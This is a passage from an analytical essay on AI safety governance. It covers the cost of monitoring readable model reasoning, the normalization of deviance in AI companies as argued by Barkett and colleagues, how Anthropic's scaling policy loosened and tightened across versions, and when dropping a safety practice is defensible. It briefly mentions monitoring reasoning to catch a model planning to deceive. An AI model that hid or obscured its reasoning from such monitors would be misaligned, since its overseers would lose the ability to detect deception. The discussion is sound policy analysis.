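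Developers have their own reasons to keep the text readable. It helps their engineers find out why a model failed, and some customers like to check the reasoning. Developers would weigh these benefits against the cost of monitoring and any speed or ability they could gain by giving up readable text. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring, introduced as Astra approached the Critical threshold, adds about 20 percent to its computing costs. That figure may cover more than reading the written reasoning, but it gives an idea of what a company might save by monitoring less.

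If one company gained a clear advantage from reasoning that nobody can read, others could quickly follow. They would face the same choice as with a pause, whether to keep a safety practice while a rival moves ahead, and they could give up readable reasoning without invoking an escape clause or announcing the change. A public rule requiring developers to report how much of a model's reasoning they can monitor would at least make such a change visible.

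### Normalization of deviance

The earlier condition for turning off a practice assumes that someone weighs its benefits against its drawbacks, but some safety practices decay without anyone deciding to drop them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the phrase "normalization of deviance" for the way an organisation comes to accept breaches of its safety norms because nothing terrible has followed. She developed the idea by studying the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, and each safe landing made the damage seem more acceptable.

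Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply the idea to AI companies. They describe four mechanisms and illustrate them with *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners:

| Mechanism | Historical case | Parallel in AI, according to Barkett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's delayed launch schedule left engineers having to prove that a launch was unsafe | Companies compete to release models first |
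| False assurance from past success | Earlier shuttle flights survived with damaged seals | A release without disaster makes the next one seem safer |
| Structural secrecy | Reactor operators handled faults informally, so the information did not reach people who could act on it | Safety staff may not influence decisions to release a model |
| Weaker independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the aviation regulator | Developers write, test and enforce their own safety policies |

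Past success is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. *Challenger* was lost on the twenty-fifth shuttle flight. If the chance of disaster had been 1 in 25 on every flight, the first 24 flights would still all have been safe about 38 percent of the time. With a risk of 1 in 1,000, they would all have been safe about 98 percent of the time. The safe record was therefore only 2.6 times as likely under the lower risk, which is little reason to ignore damaged seals. Barkett and colleagues go too far in calling the inference from past success logically invalid, since past success is still some evidence of safety.

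Barkett and colleagues argue by analogy and acknowledge its limits. They chose three disasters that investigators had studied closely, which shows how the mechanisms operate but not how often they lead to failure. Other organisations may have worked under the same pressures for decades without an accident. A damaged seal is also easier to inspect than a fault in an AI model. AI companies employ many people who study these risks, and NASA and Boeing did not do this to the same extent, but Barkett and colleagues doubt that awareness is enough. They write that the evidence so far, including the changes to company policies, fits both normalization and ordinary learning.

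They do suggest a way to tell the two apart. If companies are learning, their policies should change when new safety information arrives, and thresholds should become better defined or stricter. If deviance is becoming normal, the wording should become more permissive and provisions about competitors more firmly established, with changes that follow competitive events. Anthropic's published log of changes allows a first attempt at this test:

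| Version | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Third-level security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | None |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general pledge to pause | Regular Risk Reports and published safety goals |
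| 3.2, April 2026 | None | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.4, July 2026 | At least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Report, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a public report |

The new duties to publish and to allow outside review fit the learning account, but the treatment of competitors fits normalization better, since it grew from an emergency exception into the main reason for rewriting the policy. The timing of version 2.2 also looks awkward, because Anthropic relaxed the third-level standard in the same month the standard first took effect. Anthropic explained that the dangers in question did not depend on theft by a few insiders. That may be right, but the reasons in the log are Anthropic's own, and one company's history is a small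 sample. Competition and safety information can also arrive together, as when a rival releases a more capable model.

### When it is right to drop a practice

Abandoning a practice does not always reduce safety. Anthropic's first policy required it to repeat its full set of tests every three months, which it found left its teams too little time to improve them. It once finished three days late and thought the extra time had produced better tests. A longer interval may therefore have been safer, though it also gives a model more time to improve between tests. Similarly, OpenAI removed misleading scores when it withdrew its flawed coding benchmarks.

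Williams and Freund make a similar case for ending the pledge to pause, although they disliked the change at first. As they see it, Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, kept the pledge and used the escape clause, or admitted that it would not pause alone. They prefer the admission because using the clause would have given the company a reason to understate the danger its models added. The old thresholds already had a similar effect, since declaring that a model had crossed one could have serious consequences for the company. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is more critical of the new policy but agrees that breaking a commitment openly is better than breaking it silently later.

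Whether a company was honest about a pledge is a separate question from whether the pledge was useful. Even a doubtful promise gave critics something to hold Anthropic to. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without adding the new reports. They also note that Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on what rivals do, such as a minimum number of safety staff.

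A replacement for a safety practice is good enough if it does the same job. If researchers learned to read a model's internal numbers reliably, developers could give up readable reasoning and still detect a plan to deceive. They could check this by using both methods on the same models before relying on the new one. Anthropic's Risk Reports do a different job from the pledge they partly replaced. They give outsiders more information about the danger, but if a report shows that the risk is unacceptably high, the policy does not generally require Anthropic to stop. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead, and they need the approval of the board and the Trust if the case for going ahead rests largely on what competitors are doing.
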